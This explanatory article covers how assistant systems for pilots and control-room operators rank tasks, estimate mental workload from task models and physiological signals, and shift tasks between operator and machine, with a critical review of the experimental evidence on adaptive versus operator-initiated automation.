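The operator can carry on undisturbed for as long as the smallest slack on the list. Here the operator can keep replanning for 15 more seconds and still finish the reply 25 seconds from now and the check 45 seconds from now. If replanning had needed only another 10 seconds, the assistant would have had no reason to interrupt.

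Ranking by slack alone puts the trivial reply above the check. At first this does no harm, since the operator can do the reply in 10 seconds and still finish the check 20 seconds before it is due. Computer scientists use the same rule to schedule programs on a processor. They have proved that always running the program with the least slack meets every deadline if any order can, provided that switching between programs takes no time. The guarantee fails when no order meets every deadline, which is when an operator needs help.

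Suppose the operator keeps replanning for another 22 seconds. The reply is now due in 3 seconds but takes 10, so its slack is −7. The check is due in 28 seconds and has a slack of 8. Ranking by slack still puts the reply first, although it can no longer be on time, and spending 10 seconds on it makes the check late too.

| Order | Starting now | Starting after 22 more seconds of replanning |
|---|---|---|
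| Reply, then check | Both on time | Reply 7 seconds late, check 2 seconds late |
| Check, then reply | Check on time, reply 5 seconds late | Check on time, reply 27 seconds late |
| Rest of the replanning, then reply, then check | Reply 30 seconds late, check 25 seconds late | Reply 30 seconds late, check 25 seconds late |

The ranking therefore needs to include how important a task is, measured by the penalty for failing it, as well as how urgent it is, measured by slack. Suppose a late check has a penalty of 100 and a late reply has a penalty of 1. After the 22 seconds, doing the reply first makes both tasks late, for a total penalty of 101. Doing the check first makes only the reply late, for a penalty of 1, so the check should come first.

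The assistant compares whole orders of tasks. For each order, it adds up the penalties for every task that would be late, then chooses the order with the lowest total. Combining the two measures into one score for each task, for instance by dividing its lateness penalty by its slack, can produce a worse order. At the start of the example, the check would score 100/30, or about 3.3, and the reply 1/15, or about 0.07. The operator would do the check first and be 5 seconds late with the reply, although there was time for both. Three tasks have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so the software would have to take shortcuts.

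The durations are also only estimates. A routine radio call can turn into a long conversation, and if the operator replies first and the call takes more than 30 seconds, the check will be late. With the same penalties, doing the check first incurs a penalty of 1 for the late reply, while replying first incurs 101 if the call overruns and nothing otherwise. The check should therefore come first if the chance of an overrun is above about 1 per cent, unless the operator can break off the call. Pilots learn a similar order of priorities as "aviate, navigate, communicate".

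The example also counts each task as either on time or late, regardless of the length of the delay. A reply that is 5 seconds late is usually harmless, but it is dangerous for the landing gear to be still extending at touchdown. A better model would increase the penalty for each task as the delay grows, but engineers would then have to estimate a curve for every task instead of a single number.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

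If a task is missing from the task model, the assistant cannot remind anyone to do it, and the crew appear to have spare time while they are doing it. For example, if a helicopter crew are calming a panicking passenger and the model has no such task, the assistant detects only a neglected radio reply and perhaps an idle commander. It correctly calculates the remaining tasks' slack from the clock, but the crew have less time for them than it assumes. Adding the missing task after the flight fixes the problem only for that task.

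Misreading the crew's intentions is difficult to avoid when most departures from the plan are deliberate. Suppose that 90 of every 100 departures are deliberate and 10 are mistakes, and that the assistant detects nine of the ten mistakes but also classes 20 per cent of the deliberate departures as mistakes. It will issue 27 warnings, 18 of them wrong. A crew who find that two out of three warnings are wrong will probably start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

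The opposite error, in which Lenz and Onken's CAMA takes a mistake for a deliberate change, is harder to notice. CAMA then judges the pilot's next actions against a plan that includes the mistake. The forgotten task may disappear from the list, so the assistant no longer counts it as neglected. Asking the pilot would prevent this, but every question takes up some of the pilot's attention, which the assistant is supposed to save. Asking makes most sense when a mistake and a deliberate change are about equally likely and a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

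Conflicting goals can make the ranking unreliable even when the task model is complete and the assistant has assessed the pilot correctly. Brüggenwirth and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with two goals, to take the shortest way home and to stay away from missile sites. It flew straight towards home until it came too close to a site, turned away until it was far enough off, and then headed home again. The software pursued only one goal at a time and did not look ahead. The resulting path looked like a sensible curve around the site, but in a less favourable layout the aircraft could have flown in loops.

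An assistant that doesn't look ahead might tell a crew to keep clear of a threat, then to hurry because they are falling behind schedule, then to keep clear again. Looking ahead would let it detect that the two instructions undo each other. It would still have to decide how much delay to accept to reduce the danger, which depends on the mission, as does the risk threshold for adopting a task.

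## How does it know that the operator is overloaded?

An assistant that simplifies or takes over a task needs evidence that the operator cannot cope alone. Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so the assistant has to infer it. It can calculate workload from the tasks the operator is doing, which also lets it predict future workload and identify the tasks responsible, but the calculation is based on a typical operator. The assistant can also measure signs of effort in the operator's body and behaviour. These signs reflect how this particular person is reacting, but they don't identify the cause.

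### Adding up what the tasks demand

The calculation goes back to the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who argued that people have several limited mental resources instead of a single pool. A driver can follow a winding road while listening to the news but not while reading it, mainly because reading and steering both need the eyes.

Brand and Schulte's helicopter assistant applies this idea with eight channels. Seeing, hearing and thinking each have a spatial and a verbal channel, and responding has one channel for the hands and one for the voice. The task model stores a demand vector of eight numbers for every task. When a pilot does several tasks at once, the assistant combines their vectors using a conflict matrix, a table of penalties for tasks that compete for the same or similar channels.

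Horrey and Wickens (2003), in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*, set out the calculation for two simultaneous tasks. A demand of 0 means that a task does not use a channel, 1 that it makes some use of it, and 2 or more that it is harder. If *a* and *b* are the demands of the two tasks and *c* is the penalty for a pair of channels, then

interference = Σ (*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*) + Σ *cᵢⱼ*.

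The first sum adds up the demands of both tasks. The second adds a penalty for every pair of channels where one task uses channel *i* and the other uses channel *j*. The penalties start at 0.2, the baseline for doing two things at once, and reach 1 when both tasks need the voice, since a person can't say two things at the same time.

Suppose a helicopter pilot is flying by hand when a message arrives from headquarters. The demands in this example are invented, but the penalties come from Horrey and Wickens. Flying places a demand of 1 on each of three channels: focal vision (the sharp central vision used for reading), spatial thinking and the hands. The message places a demand of 1 on verbal thinking and another 1 on focal vision if the pilot reads it, or on verbal hearing if the pilot listens to it. The demands total 5 either way, but the penalties differ.

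| Channel used for flying | Reading the message | Hearing the message | Thinking about the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spatial thinking | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hands | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Reading the message adds 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 in penalties, for a total interference of 8.4. Hearing it adds 1.1 + 1.5 = 2.6, for a total of 7.6. An assistant using this calculation would therefore speak the message. An earlier Munich assistant likewise sent its messages through whichever channel had the least load.

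The penalties in the matrix depend only on whether a task uses a channel. If the message were harder to read, its demand on vision would rise from 1 to 2, which would raise the first sum but leave the penalties the same.

### Predicting a peak before it comes

Because the assistant stores a plan and the usual duration of each task, it can do the same calculation for the next few minutes. Brand and Schulte's assistant puts the planned tasks on a timeline, works out which ones will overlap, and looks for periods when the combined demand exceeds a threshold. In one example, a crew is about to enter an operating area and also has to plan part of the mission. The crew could manage either job alone, but the assistant predicts a peak in demand where they overlap.

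In a simplified example with invented figures, flying takes 50 per cent of a pilot's capacity. A radio call, due in 60 seconds, will take another 20 per cent for 20 seconds. Ten seconds into the call, the pilot also has to start replanning the route, which takes 45 per cent. For the ten seconds when all three tasks overlap, the load will be 50 + 20 + 45 = 115 per cent. A heart monitor would detect nothing unusual yet, because the pilot is only flying. The assistant can predict the overload more than a minute ahead and suggest making the call now. The load would then be 70 per cent during the call and 95 per cent during the replanning, without the assistant having to take over any task.

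The forecast cannot include an engine failure or a newly discovered missile site. It also depends on the crew following the plan roughly on time. If the pilot postpones the call until the replanning starts, the workload peak returns.

### How well does the calculation match real people?

Horrey and Wickens tested their model on 25 people in a driving simulator. The drivers read back telephone numbers while driving on three kinds of road. The numbers appeared near their line of sight or on a lower display, or were spoken through the loudspeakers. The model's predictions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in how much longer the drivers took to respond to the numbers. Wickens gives this figure as 92 per cent in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) without explaining the difference.

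The figure was 98 per cent for reactions to road hazards, but that result rests on only three data points, and a straight line will often pass close to three points. It was 2 per cent for keeping in lane. Horrey and Wickens explain that the drivers protected their steering and let the other tasks suffer. An assistant that judged a pilot's load by how accurately he held his course could make a serious mistake, because he might hold a steady course even after he stopped noticing other aircraft.

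People do not always divide their attention between tasks as the multiple-resource model assumes. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, had 24 pilots fly one or two simulated unmanned aircraft. Spoken failure warnings let the pilots do much more in parallel, as the model predicts. But other results better fitted a model with a single pool of capacity, or one in which tasks queue and people do them one at a time. When tasks queue, adding another mainly causes delay, so an assistant that only adds up demands may report a peak in workload when the pilot will only be late. El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) refine the model further in *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR*, which also examines the effects of task priority and the distance between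 displays.

A bigger difficulty is that the model only ranks combinations of tasks, while the assistant has to decide whether this pilot is overloaded now. Wickens stresses that the model predicts relative differences, and that researchers have no single scale on which to mark the "red line" where spare capacity ends and overload begins. Honecker's Munich dissertation, *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung* (2021), sets a limit by scaling each channel from 0 to 1, where 1 means that any further demand would overload the pilot. The accuracy of this limit depends on how well experts have judged the demand of each task.

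The assistant may also be unsure what the pilot is doing. Suppose it assigns a belief of 0.3 to the pilot planning a route and 0.1 to him not planning one, and leaves the remaining 0.6 unassigned to either. If planning takes half his capacity for spatial thinking, the expected demand lies between 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Honecker's assistant uses the lower figure to avoid intervening on speculation, so it is likely to underestimate silent mental work.

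### Neerincx's model on a warship

Control rooms have a kind of overload that is hard to express in channels. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, argues that Wickens's model does not deal well enough with the changing demands of solving problems in a naval command centre. His own model, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses three factors:

- the percentage of the available time that the operator is occupied
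- the share of actions that require working out a solution, as opposed to using a skill or following a known procedure
- the number of switches between task sets, each of which combines a goal with the knowledge and equipment it involves.

Neerincx and his colleagues used the model to check the design of a control centre for a new Dutch frigate before the navy built it. They devised about 40 scenarios and analysed two: a fire in the galley while the ship was in harbour with a small crew, and severe damage in wartime. Navy experts estimated the shortest and longest time each action would take and how much reasoning it would require.

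No one in either scenario was busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Designers often treat 70 to 80 per cent as the limit, so an analysis of time alone would have found no overload. But in the fast version of the wartime scenario, one manager had to switch between task sets every 67 seconds on average. For five minutes, one operator had to switch every 20 seconds, almost always to something he had to work out, while also using the new computer system 19 times. Neerincx expected him to fall behind and delay the rest of the crew, because others depended on his work.

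These figures came from expert estimates. However, a separate study in a full-scale simulator of a frigate's control centre found that performance dropped substantially under the combinations of the three factors that the model marks as problematic.

The three factors also suggest what kind of help to give. For a ship's bridge, Neerincx designed a scheduler that lists emergencies by priority, to help the operator switch between them, and a function that supplies the right procedure, so that the operator has less to work out. He warns that operators under time pressure have little attention to spare for such tools, so the tools must save much more time than they take.

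Neerincx's model also covers underload, which occurs when all three factors stay low for a long time. A different problem arises when an operator has to watch a process continuously but rarely has to think or act. Performance can start to fall after ten minutes, even though the operator is constantly occupied. Neerincx cites research suggesting that the only workable way to reduce the stress of such monitoring is to let people stop when they get bored, which a pilot cannot do. Brand and Schulte's assistant has no trigger for underload, so it does nothing for a bored pilot until he misses a task or something else goes wrong.

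### Measuring the person

Mental effort widens the pupils, tends to make the heartbeat more regular, and changes brain activity in ways that electrodes or infrared light can detect. These signals could reveal that a tired pilot is struggling with a task the model rates as easy. But pupils also widen in the dark, and being shot at raises a pilot's heart rate whatever task he is doing.

In *Workload-Adaptive Human Interface to Aid Robust Decision Making in Human-System Interface*, Miller, Peterson and colleagues (2014) recorded the heartbeats of 13 people doing a laboratory task at four levels of difficulty. Three heart measures and response time together accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in participants' ratings of their own workload. An assistant that guessed each person's rating from these measures would still typically be off by about two-thirds as much as one that guessed the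 average every time.

The software is less accurate when it assesses someone it has no earlier data on. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) tested this with 72 people, training the software on 71 of them and testing it on the one left out, for each person in turn. The best combination of facial movement and task performance reached a balanced accuracy of 52.9 per cent, so it was wrong nearly half the time when every level of load counted equally. The same kind of facial measure alone reached 41.6 per cent. Facial movements reflected load within one person, but the pattern did not transfer reliably to others.

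*ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) suggests that the same problem occurs in brain recordings because software may learn the stable individual features of each person's brain activity instead of the signs of workload. The method is designed to find patterns of connections that stay the same across people. Its tests also leave out one person at a time, and one of its three data sets comes from air traffic controllers.

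Software can avoid some of this problem by calibrating itself to each operator. But a calibration may no longer be right a few days later, when the same pilot has slept badly or the electrodes sit slightly differently. Testing on people left out of the training data does not show whether a calibration stays accurate over time. The accuracy figures above also do not come from real flights or control-room shifts, where operators move, talk and react to real danger, so they do not justify having the system take over a task based on sensor readings alone.

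Such signals can be combined with the calculation. Miller and colleagues planned to estimate load from upcoming tasks and then use physiological signals to correct the estimate for the individual. *Monte Carlo Methods for Real-time Driver Workload Estimation using a Cognitive Architecture* (2018) estimates load by simulating a driver's thinking from what the driver can see, and uses blood-oxygen readings from the brain to check the estimate. An improved version also takes the driver's actions into account.

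### Why the cause matters

Even a perfect workload sensor would not give the assistant enough information to choose how to help. Wickens points out that physiological measures do not generally show which mental resource someone is using. If a pilot is overloaded because he is studying a map while flying, another map on the display will make things worse, whereas a spoken direction might help.

In the take-off case from Brand and Schulte's trials, the assistant had a more useful diagnosis, because the pilot's two current tasks both placed heavy demands on spatial vision and spatial thinking. The assistant could take neither task off him, but the diagnosis showed that he couldn't take on the checklist as well, so it could keep the checklist from adding to his load.

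High load is also not always a problem. A pilot may be working hard but doing everything on time, and an interruption would only add to the work. The assistant needs the task model to detect that the pilot is keeping up.

### False alarms, delays and switching back and forth

A system that checks workload frequently can raise many false alarms even if most of its checks are correct. Suppose a sensor checks a pilot's load every ten seconds and wrongly reports overload in 5 per cent of checks. On a two-hour flight with no overload, it would make 720 checks and raise about 36 false alarms.

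The assistant could wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 per flight, but the actual reduction would be smaller because the cause of one error, such as a hot cockpit, may still be present at the next check. Real alarms would also arrive at least 20 seconds after the first warning sign. In the earlier landing example, the whole escalation from the first alert to lowering the gear took about that long. If each check detects real overload only 80 per cent of the time, the first three checks would all detect it in only about half of cases.

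The task-based estimate also has delays. Compared with experts' records of what pilots were doing, Honecker's software made large errors over periods of a few hundred milliseconds. Averaging over a longer time gave a more plausible estimate of general load, but an average responds slowly to sudden changes. The software also lowers its belief in a task gradually after the last sign of it, because a pilot may still be thinking about the route after looking away from the map. If the half-life were ten seconds, for example, a belief of 0.8 would still be 0.4 ten seconds later. If the pilot had already finished the task, the assistant would still be counting it as part of the pilot's load.

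An assistant can also keep taking over a task and returning it even when its measurements are perfect. Suppose it takes over a task whenever the pilot's load exceeds 90 per cent and returns it whenever the load falls below 90. The pilot is at 95 per cent, and 20 points of that come from watching video from an unmanned aircraft. The assistant takes over the video, and the load drops to 75. It then gives the video back, the load returns to 95, and the cycle starts again. A checklist doesn't cause this problem, because once the assistant has completed it, there is nothing to give back.

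Engineers usually prevent such cycling in control systems with two thresholds. Here the assistant should return the video only when the pilot's other work falls below 70 per cent, since 70 + 20 = 90. If the load tends to fluctuate, the gap has to be wider, or the assistant has to wait for a minimum time before each change. The task model makes this easier because the assistant can calculate what the load would be with the task added back, whereas a heart monitor measures only the current load. With a wide gap, however, the pilot goes longer without the video and may lose track of what it shows.

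### Who may see the operator's data?

Employers could also use sensors that detect overload to monitor their staff, for example to find out which controllers tire early in a shift or which pilots become stressed under pressure. An operator who fears this may refuse to wear the sensors.

SESAR 3 JU's *D2.2* (2024), a report from a European air traffic research programme, describes the CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) project. CODA combines predictions of controllers' upcoming tasks with physiological measurements of workload, stress and fatigue, so that a digital assistant can step in before problems occur. The project assumes that assessing controllers' mental states in real time is allowed. This assumption did not yet have to hold in an actual control room, because the project aimed only to show that the concept was feasible (level 2 of 9 on the usual scale of technological readiness).

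In the European Union, the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble treats fatigue as a physical state and lists systems that detect tired pilots as an example outside the ban. Workload seems closer to fatigue than to emotion, but stress is harder to classify. Data protection law also sets stricter rules for health data, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by an employer who could penalise them for refusing.

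An assistant needs much less data than its sensors collect. It could process the signals on board, use only the resulting workload estimate, and delete the recordings after the flight. International standards already require airlines' programmes for analysing routine flight data to be non-punitive and to protect the people the data come from. Operators could ask for the same protections, including a rule that managers may not use the data to assess or discipline anyone.

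The problem would remain without body sensors, because the Munich assistant also uses eye trackers and microphones to work out what the pilots are doing. Its record of neglected tasks could harm a pilot's career more than a heart-rate recording would. Deleting that record would protect the pilot, but engineers need it to find out how often the assistant was wrong, and investigators would want it after an accident. A possible compromise is to keep the data briefly, let only accident investigators see it in full, and give engineers anonymised extracts. But in a small squadron or control room, colleagues might still recognise whose data it was.

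## How are tasks moved between operator and machine, and who should start the move?

Once an assistant detects that the operator is overloaded, the operator's work has to change. Suppose a helicopter pilot is flying by hand, watching video from an unmanned aircraft and replanning the route around a new missile site. The work can shift in several ways, which differ in how much of it the pilot keeps.

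The pilot can delegate a task, for example by telling the machine to watch the video and report any vehicle that moves. Because he gave the order, he knows what he has delegated. He can also keep a task and let the machine do more of it, which engineers call raising the level of automation. A route planner that used to check the pilot's own route might propose a complete one instead. The assistant can simplify the display, perhaps by removing map symbols far from the route, so that the pilot keeps the same tasks but has less searching to do. It can also adopt a task, such as answering a routine request for the aircraft's position.

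Most of these changes eventually have to end, and handing a task back is difficult. If the assistant has watched the video for four minutes, the pilot needs to know what happened in that time, and a label that changes from "assistant" to "pilot" doesn't provide that information. Each side may also act as if the other had the task. Two human pilots prevent this by saying aloud who has the controls and waiting for the other to confirm. An assistant could do the same by announcing the hand-back, summarising what it has detected, and keeping the task until the pilot accepts it. In several experiments, operators did worse for a short time after a change in the level of automation, so even the right change can briefly reduce performance.

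### Sharing one stage of a task

Part of a task can move between operator and machine while the rest stays where it is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

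| Stage | Work in this stage | Threat warning | Route proposal | Autopilot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Detect the site and its position | Machine | Machine | Pilot |
| Analysis | Work out whether the route is within range | Machine | Machine | Pilot |
| Decision | Choose a new route | Pilot | Machine proposes, pilot accepts | Pilot |
| Action | Fly the new route | Pilot | Pilot | Machine |

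In the last column, the machine performs only the final stage. The airliner's collision-avoidance system, in its original form, does the reverse and performs everything except flying the manoeuvre.

Which stage of a task the machine takes over affects the operator as much as how much of the work it does. The American National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, concludes that software that helps people understand a situation is the least likely to leave them out of the loop, while software that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting, is the most likely. Rieth, who researched air traffic controllers, similarly argues in Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence once automation moves from information to decisions.

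The four stages are coarse, however. "Information automation is high" could mean that the machine points the sensors, filters the results, or both. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) proposes replacing the stages with specific tasks from a task model. A designer would then write that the machine chooses where to point the sensors and reports its choice to the operator.

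The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's suggestion that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions are often wrong there. The stages do not always come in order. For example, a pilot who has already half decided on the northern valley will look for information about it. The model is more reliable as a checklist of what people and machines can share than as a way to predict how well they will perform.

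### The case for letting the machine start the shift

Asking for help is itself a task. The operator has to notice that things are going badly, decide what to give up, find the right control and operate it. If a pilot is already using 95 per cent of his capacity and asking takes another 10, he does not have enough left to ask. Asking therefore becomes harder as his need for help grows. Adaptive allocation, in which the machine decides when tasks move, spares him that work.

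An overloaded operator may also judge his own state poorly, because judging it takes attention too. Operators also differ, so help on a fixed schedule arrives too late for one and gets in the way of another. A machine that tracks each operator's performance can in principle help the one who is struggling and leave the other alone.

In some emergencies, the operator cannot request help. US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the flight controls when a collision with the ground is imminent, even if the pilot is unconscious. According to the National Academies report, the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots more complacent.

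To start moving a task, the machine needs a trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, signals from the operator's body, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. Events are the simplest trigger and the easiest for a crew to predict. For instance, a fighter's software could switch on all the aircraft's defences whenever a missile launcher appears. But it would do so even if the pilot was already dealing with the launcher, and it would do nothing in an emergency that nobody had listed. The other triggers respond to the operator, so they are subject to the errors and delays of workload estimates.

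### The case for leaving it to the operator

In adaptable allocation, the operator decides when tasks move. The best argument for it is that the operator has information the machine lacks. A pilot working at full capacity may know that the radio call will end in ten seconds and that he will then have time for everything. Software that detects only the high load will rearrange his work just before the load drops.

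Letting the operator start the move also makes the machine more predictable. A pilot who has switched the video to the assistant knows that the assistant is watching it, and he has had a moment to prepare. If software moves the video whenever an estimate he can't see passes a threshold, he has to monitor the allocation too, and the software may take over on one approach to a landing zone but not on the next identical one. According to the National Academies, adaptable automation can lead to more trust, better situation awareness and greater acceptance, although operators may become too busy to use it.

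Adaptable allocation is probably also easier to build, since it needs no workload sensor and so avoids the errors a sensor can make. The person who asks the machine to take a task need not be the one who is overloaded. In a crew, a colleague may notice that the pilot has stopped answering and give the machine one of the pilot's tasks. This weakens the argument that the busiest operator is the least able to ask, although it does not help someone who flies alone.

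### Agreeing on plays beforehand

An operator and a machine can prepare for delegation in advance. Chris Miller's Playbook is modelled on a sports team, whose players have practised a set of plays and need only hear the name of one to know what to do. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that this kind of delegation needs a task model shared by operator and machine, so that the operator can delegate a large task or a small part of one.

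One of Miller's examples is a play called "Overfly target", in which an unmanned aircraft photographs a place. Its smaller tasks include getting airborne, flying to the target through a series of waypoints, and taking the picture. An operator with time can enter every waypoint, while a busy one can call the whole play and let the planning software choose the aircraft and the route. Either can add restrictions, such as a minimum altitude or a district to avoid.

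To delegate a play, the operator names a task and sets which resources the machine may use, such as a particular aircraft or an amount of fuel, and how freely it may decide about each part. For example, the machine might need approval before take-off but not for the route.

In Miller's versions up to 2005, the operator called the play, and the software submitted its plan for approval either before or while carrying it out. The same vocabulary could also cover what the machine may start by itself. Before take-off, a crew might agree that if headquarters asks for a routine position report while both pilots are over their workload limit, the assistant answers and shows the answer on the display. Because the pilots decide this when they have time to think, they don't have to ask for help during the workload peak, and the assistant's action doesn't surprise them. In its strongest form, this approach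 keeps the main advantages of both adaptive and adaptable allocation.

It has drawbacks of its own. The assistant still has to estimate whether the pilots are over their limit, and a crew can agree only on situations they have thought of. Experiments with plays have nevertheless gone fairly well. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots, using plays, individual waypoints or both. The National Academies reviewed this and later work and concluded that plays reduce workload, even in unpredictable settings and in situations that the plays don't quite fit. They list the effect on situation awareness as an open question, which is important because an operator who only names the play may not follow how the machine carries it out.

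### Is help at the right moment better than help on a schedule?

Supporters of adaptive allocation expect help that arrives when someone needs it to do more good than the same help at a fixed time. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this with 16 people aged 18 to 28. Each supervised a simulated unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle on twelve five-minute missions. They identified targets the aircraft found, sent the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and questions about the situation, and pressed a key when they noticed that an icon on the map had moved.

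In the manual missions, participants did everything themselves. In the static missions, software took over target identification at the halfway point. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
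|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped. Adaptive automation beat static automation on map changes, workload and radio calls, but not significantly on the questions. The paper gives the advantage on map changes as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another. Calculating it from the percentages in the table gives about 35 per cent.

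Adapting to the person seems unlikely to have produced this advantage, because the software did the same as in the static version in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Each of the 16 participants did four of these missions. In the busier ones, all of them fell below the threshold and received the help. In the quieter ones, three participants did without it the first time and one the second time. Leaving out the people who had not received the help did not change the statistical results. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the system's sensitivity to individual needs, but that sensitivity could have made a difference in only four missions. With 16 participants, chance is a more likely explanation than it would be in a larger sample.

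The experiment is good evidence that taking over one task can free the operator's attention for others, but weak evidence that the timing of the takeover should depend on the operator.

### Relieving the part that is overloaded

The timing of a handover matters little if the machine takes over a task that was not causing the operator's difficulty. In an experiment published in 2013, 60 students remotely drove a simulated ground vehicle along a set route, watched its video for armed people, and reported any icon that appeared, disappeared or moved on a map. The video and the map competed for their visual attention, while driving demanded little of their hands. One group heard a sound whenever the map changed, so they knew when to look at it, and the other group had the driving automated.

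The group with the sound identified 55 per cent of the map changes correctly, compared with 42 per cent for the group with the automatic driver. This fits Wickens's multiple-resource model, since the sound reduced the load on the busiest channel. But the group with the sound also reported more effort, 74 out of 100 compared with 62, and more time pressure. The researchers suggest that people tried harder because the sound made them aware of how many changes they were missing. An assistant that improves performance may therefore also increase workload, and a designer who measures only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

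The students also tried each kind of help either on all the time or adjusted to the demands of the task. This time they identified fewer of the changes on the map when the sound was adaptive, 50 per cent compared with 60 when it was always on. They did slightly better at spotting armed people with adaptive help, 75 per cent compared with 71.

The timing of the help explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2009 result. The task became harder or easier every six minutes, and the help followed three minutes later, to imitate the time a system would need to detect the change. The help was therefore on for half of the busy time and half of the quiet time, so it matched the demand no better than help switched on and off at random. People seem to have noticed fewer map changes mainly because they had the sound for only half as long. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would probably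 need less than three minutes, but a shorter delay causes the same mismatch when the peaks in workload are short too.

The workload measures in this experiment also gave conflicting results. Heart rhythms suggested that adjusting the sound to demand reduced workload and that adjusting the automatic driver raised it. Participants' own ratings of effort and time pressure differed between the two kinds of help, but not reliably between constant and adaptive help.

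### Who should press the button?

Neither of these experiments let the operators decide. In the early 2000s, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues directly compared letting the machine decide with letting the operator decide, in a study for NASA titled *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students had to keep a moving circle on a target with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, watch an automatic system for failures, and remember the readings of several gauges. Only the joystick task could switch between person and machine.

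In the adaptive experiment, a computer used scalp electrodes to calculate an index of engagement, which compares faster brain waves with slower ones. It switched the joystick task on and off to keep the index steady. In the adaptable experiment, participants pressed the space bar to hand the joystick task to the machine for ten seconds. Each experiment had 36 participants with usable data. Half of them controlled the switching, through their brain signals or the space bar. The other half each received the same pattern of switches as someone in the first group and could not influence it.

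Participants with the adaptive system rated their workload at 58.6 out of 100, and those with the space bar rated it at 73.5. The two groups did not differ significantly in steering, managing fuel or noticing failures. They also remembered the gauges about equally well, with 68 per cent correct in the adaptive group and 64 per cent in the space bar group. But the abstract of the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, reports better awareness of the gauges with the adaptive system, so that advantage seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

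The partners' results help to explain the difference in workload. In the adaptable experiment, partners had the same help at the same times but did not have to decide when to use it. They rated their workload at only 60.5 and made smaller fuel errors, 128 on the researchers' scale compared with 183. This is good evidence that deciding when to ask for help takes effort and attention away from other work.

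The brain measurements, however, made little difference. Partners whose joystick task switched according to somebody else's brain waves performed about as well as people whose own brain waves controlled it, and their reported workload was not significantly different (63.3 compared with 58.6). Only people who were very trusting of automation seemed to benefit, remembering the gauges better when their own brain waves controlled the switching. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for relieving people of the decision to switch than for basing that decision on their brain waves.

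The space bar was also a poor version of adaptable control because participants had to press it again every ten seconds to keep the automation on. A pilot would soon stop using an autopilot that worked this way. Most participants used the automation only about 7 per cent of the time, although a few used it up to 40 per cent. Those who pressed the bar more often steered worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues infer that asking for automation distracted them, but people who were already struggling would also have asked more often. The main comparison is also between two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

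The workload advantage did not appear in later comparisons. In a Swiss-funded experiment from the early 2010s, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly under loud noise. One group chose when to change the level of automation. For the second group, the machine changed it in response to events, and for the third, it did so in response to the person's performance. No group clearly performed best. The people who chose for themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

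The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that adaptable allocation generally did better than adaptive allocation on workload, task performance and user preference in studies comparing the two. Calhoun warned that there were few such studies. In research on air traffic controllers that Aviation Today reported in 2022, adaptable automation did not worsen performance or workload. A recent exploratory experiment on assembling gearboxes with a robot found no consistent advantage for either approach.

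The simplest explanation for the conflict is that asking for help was more of a burden in the NASA-funded experiment than in the Swiss-funded one. Steering with a joystick is continuous work, and each request gave participants only ten seconds of relief. Running an industrial process leaves more time to think, and a single change can last much longer. Participants also had only 20 minutes of practice in the NASA-funded experiment, compared with three hours of training in the Swiss-funded one. People who know a system well may be quicker to recognise when they need its help.

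The trigger for the switch probably matters too. When a machine takes over because performance has dropped, people learn that they are doing badly, which could explain the anxiety. Switching based on events or brain waves does not give them that feedback. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differed in all of these ways at once.

In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson (2025) meta-analyzed experiments from 2000 to 2025 covering industrial and similar work. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results make it hard to argue that machine-started shifts are generally a mistake, but they don't show that such shifts help more than those the operator starts.

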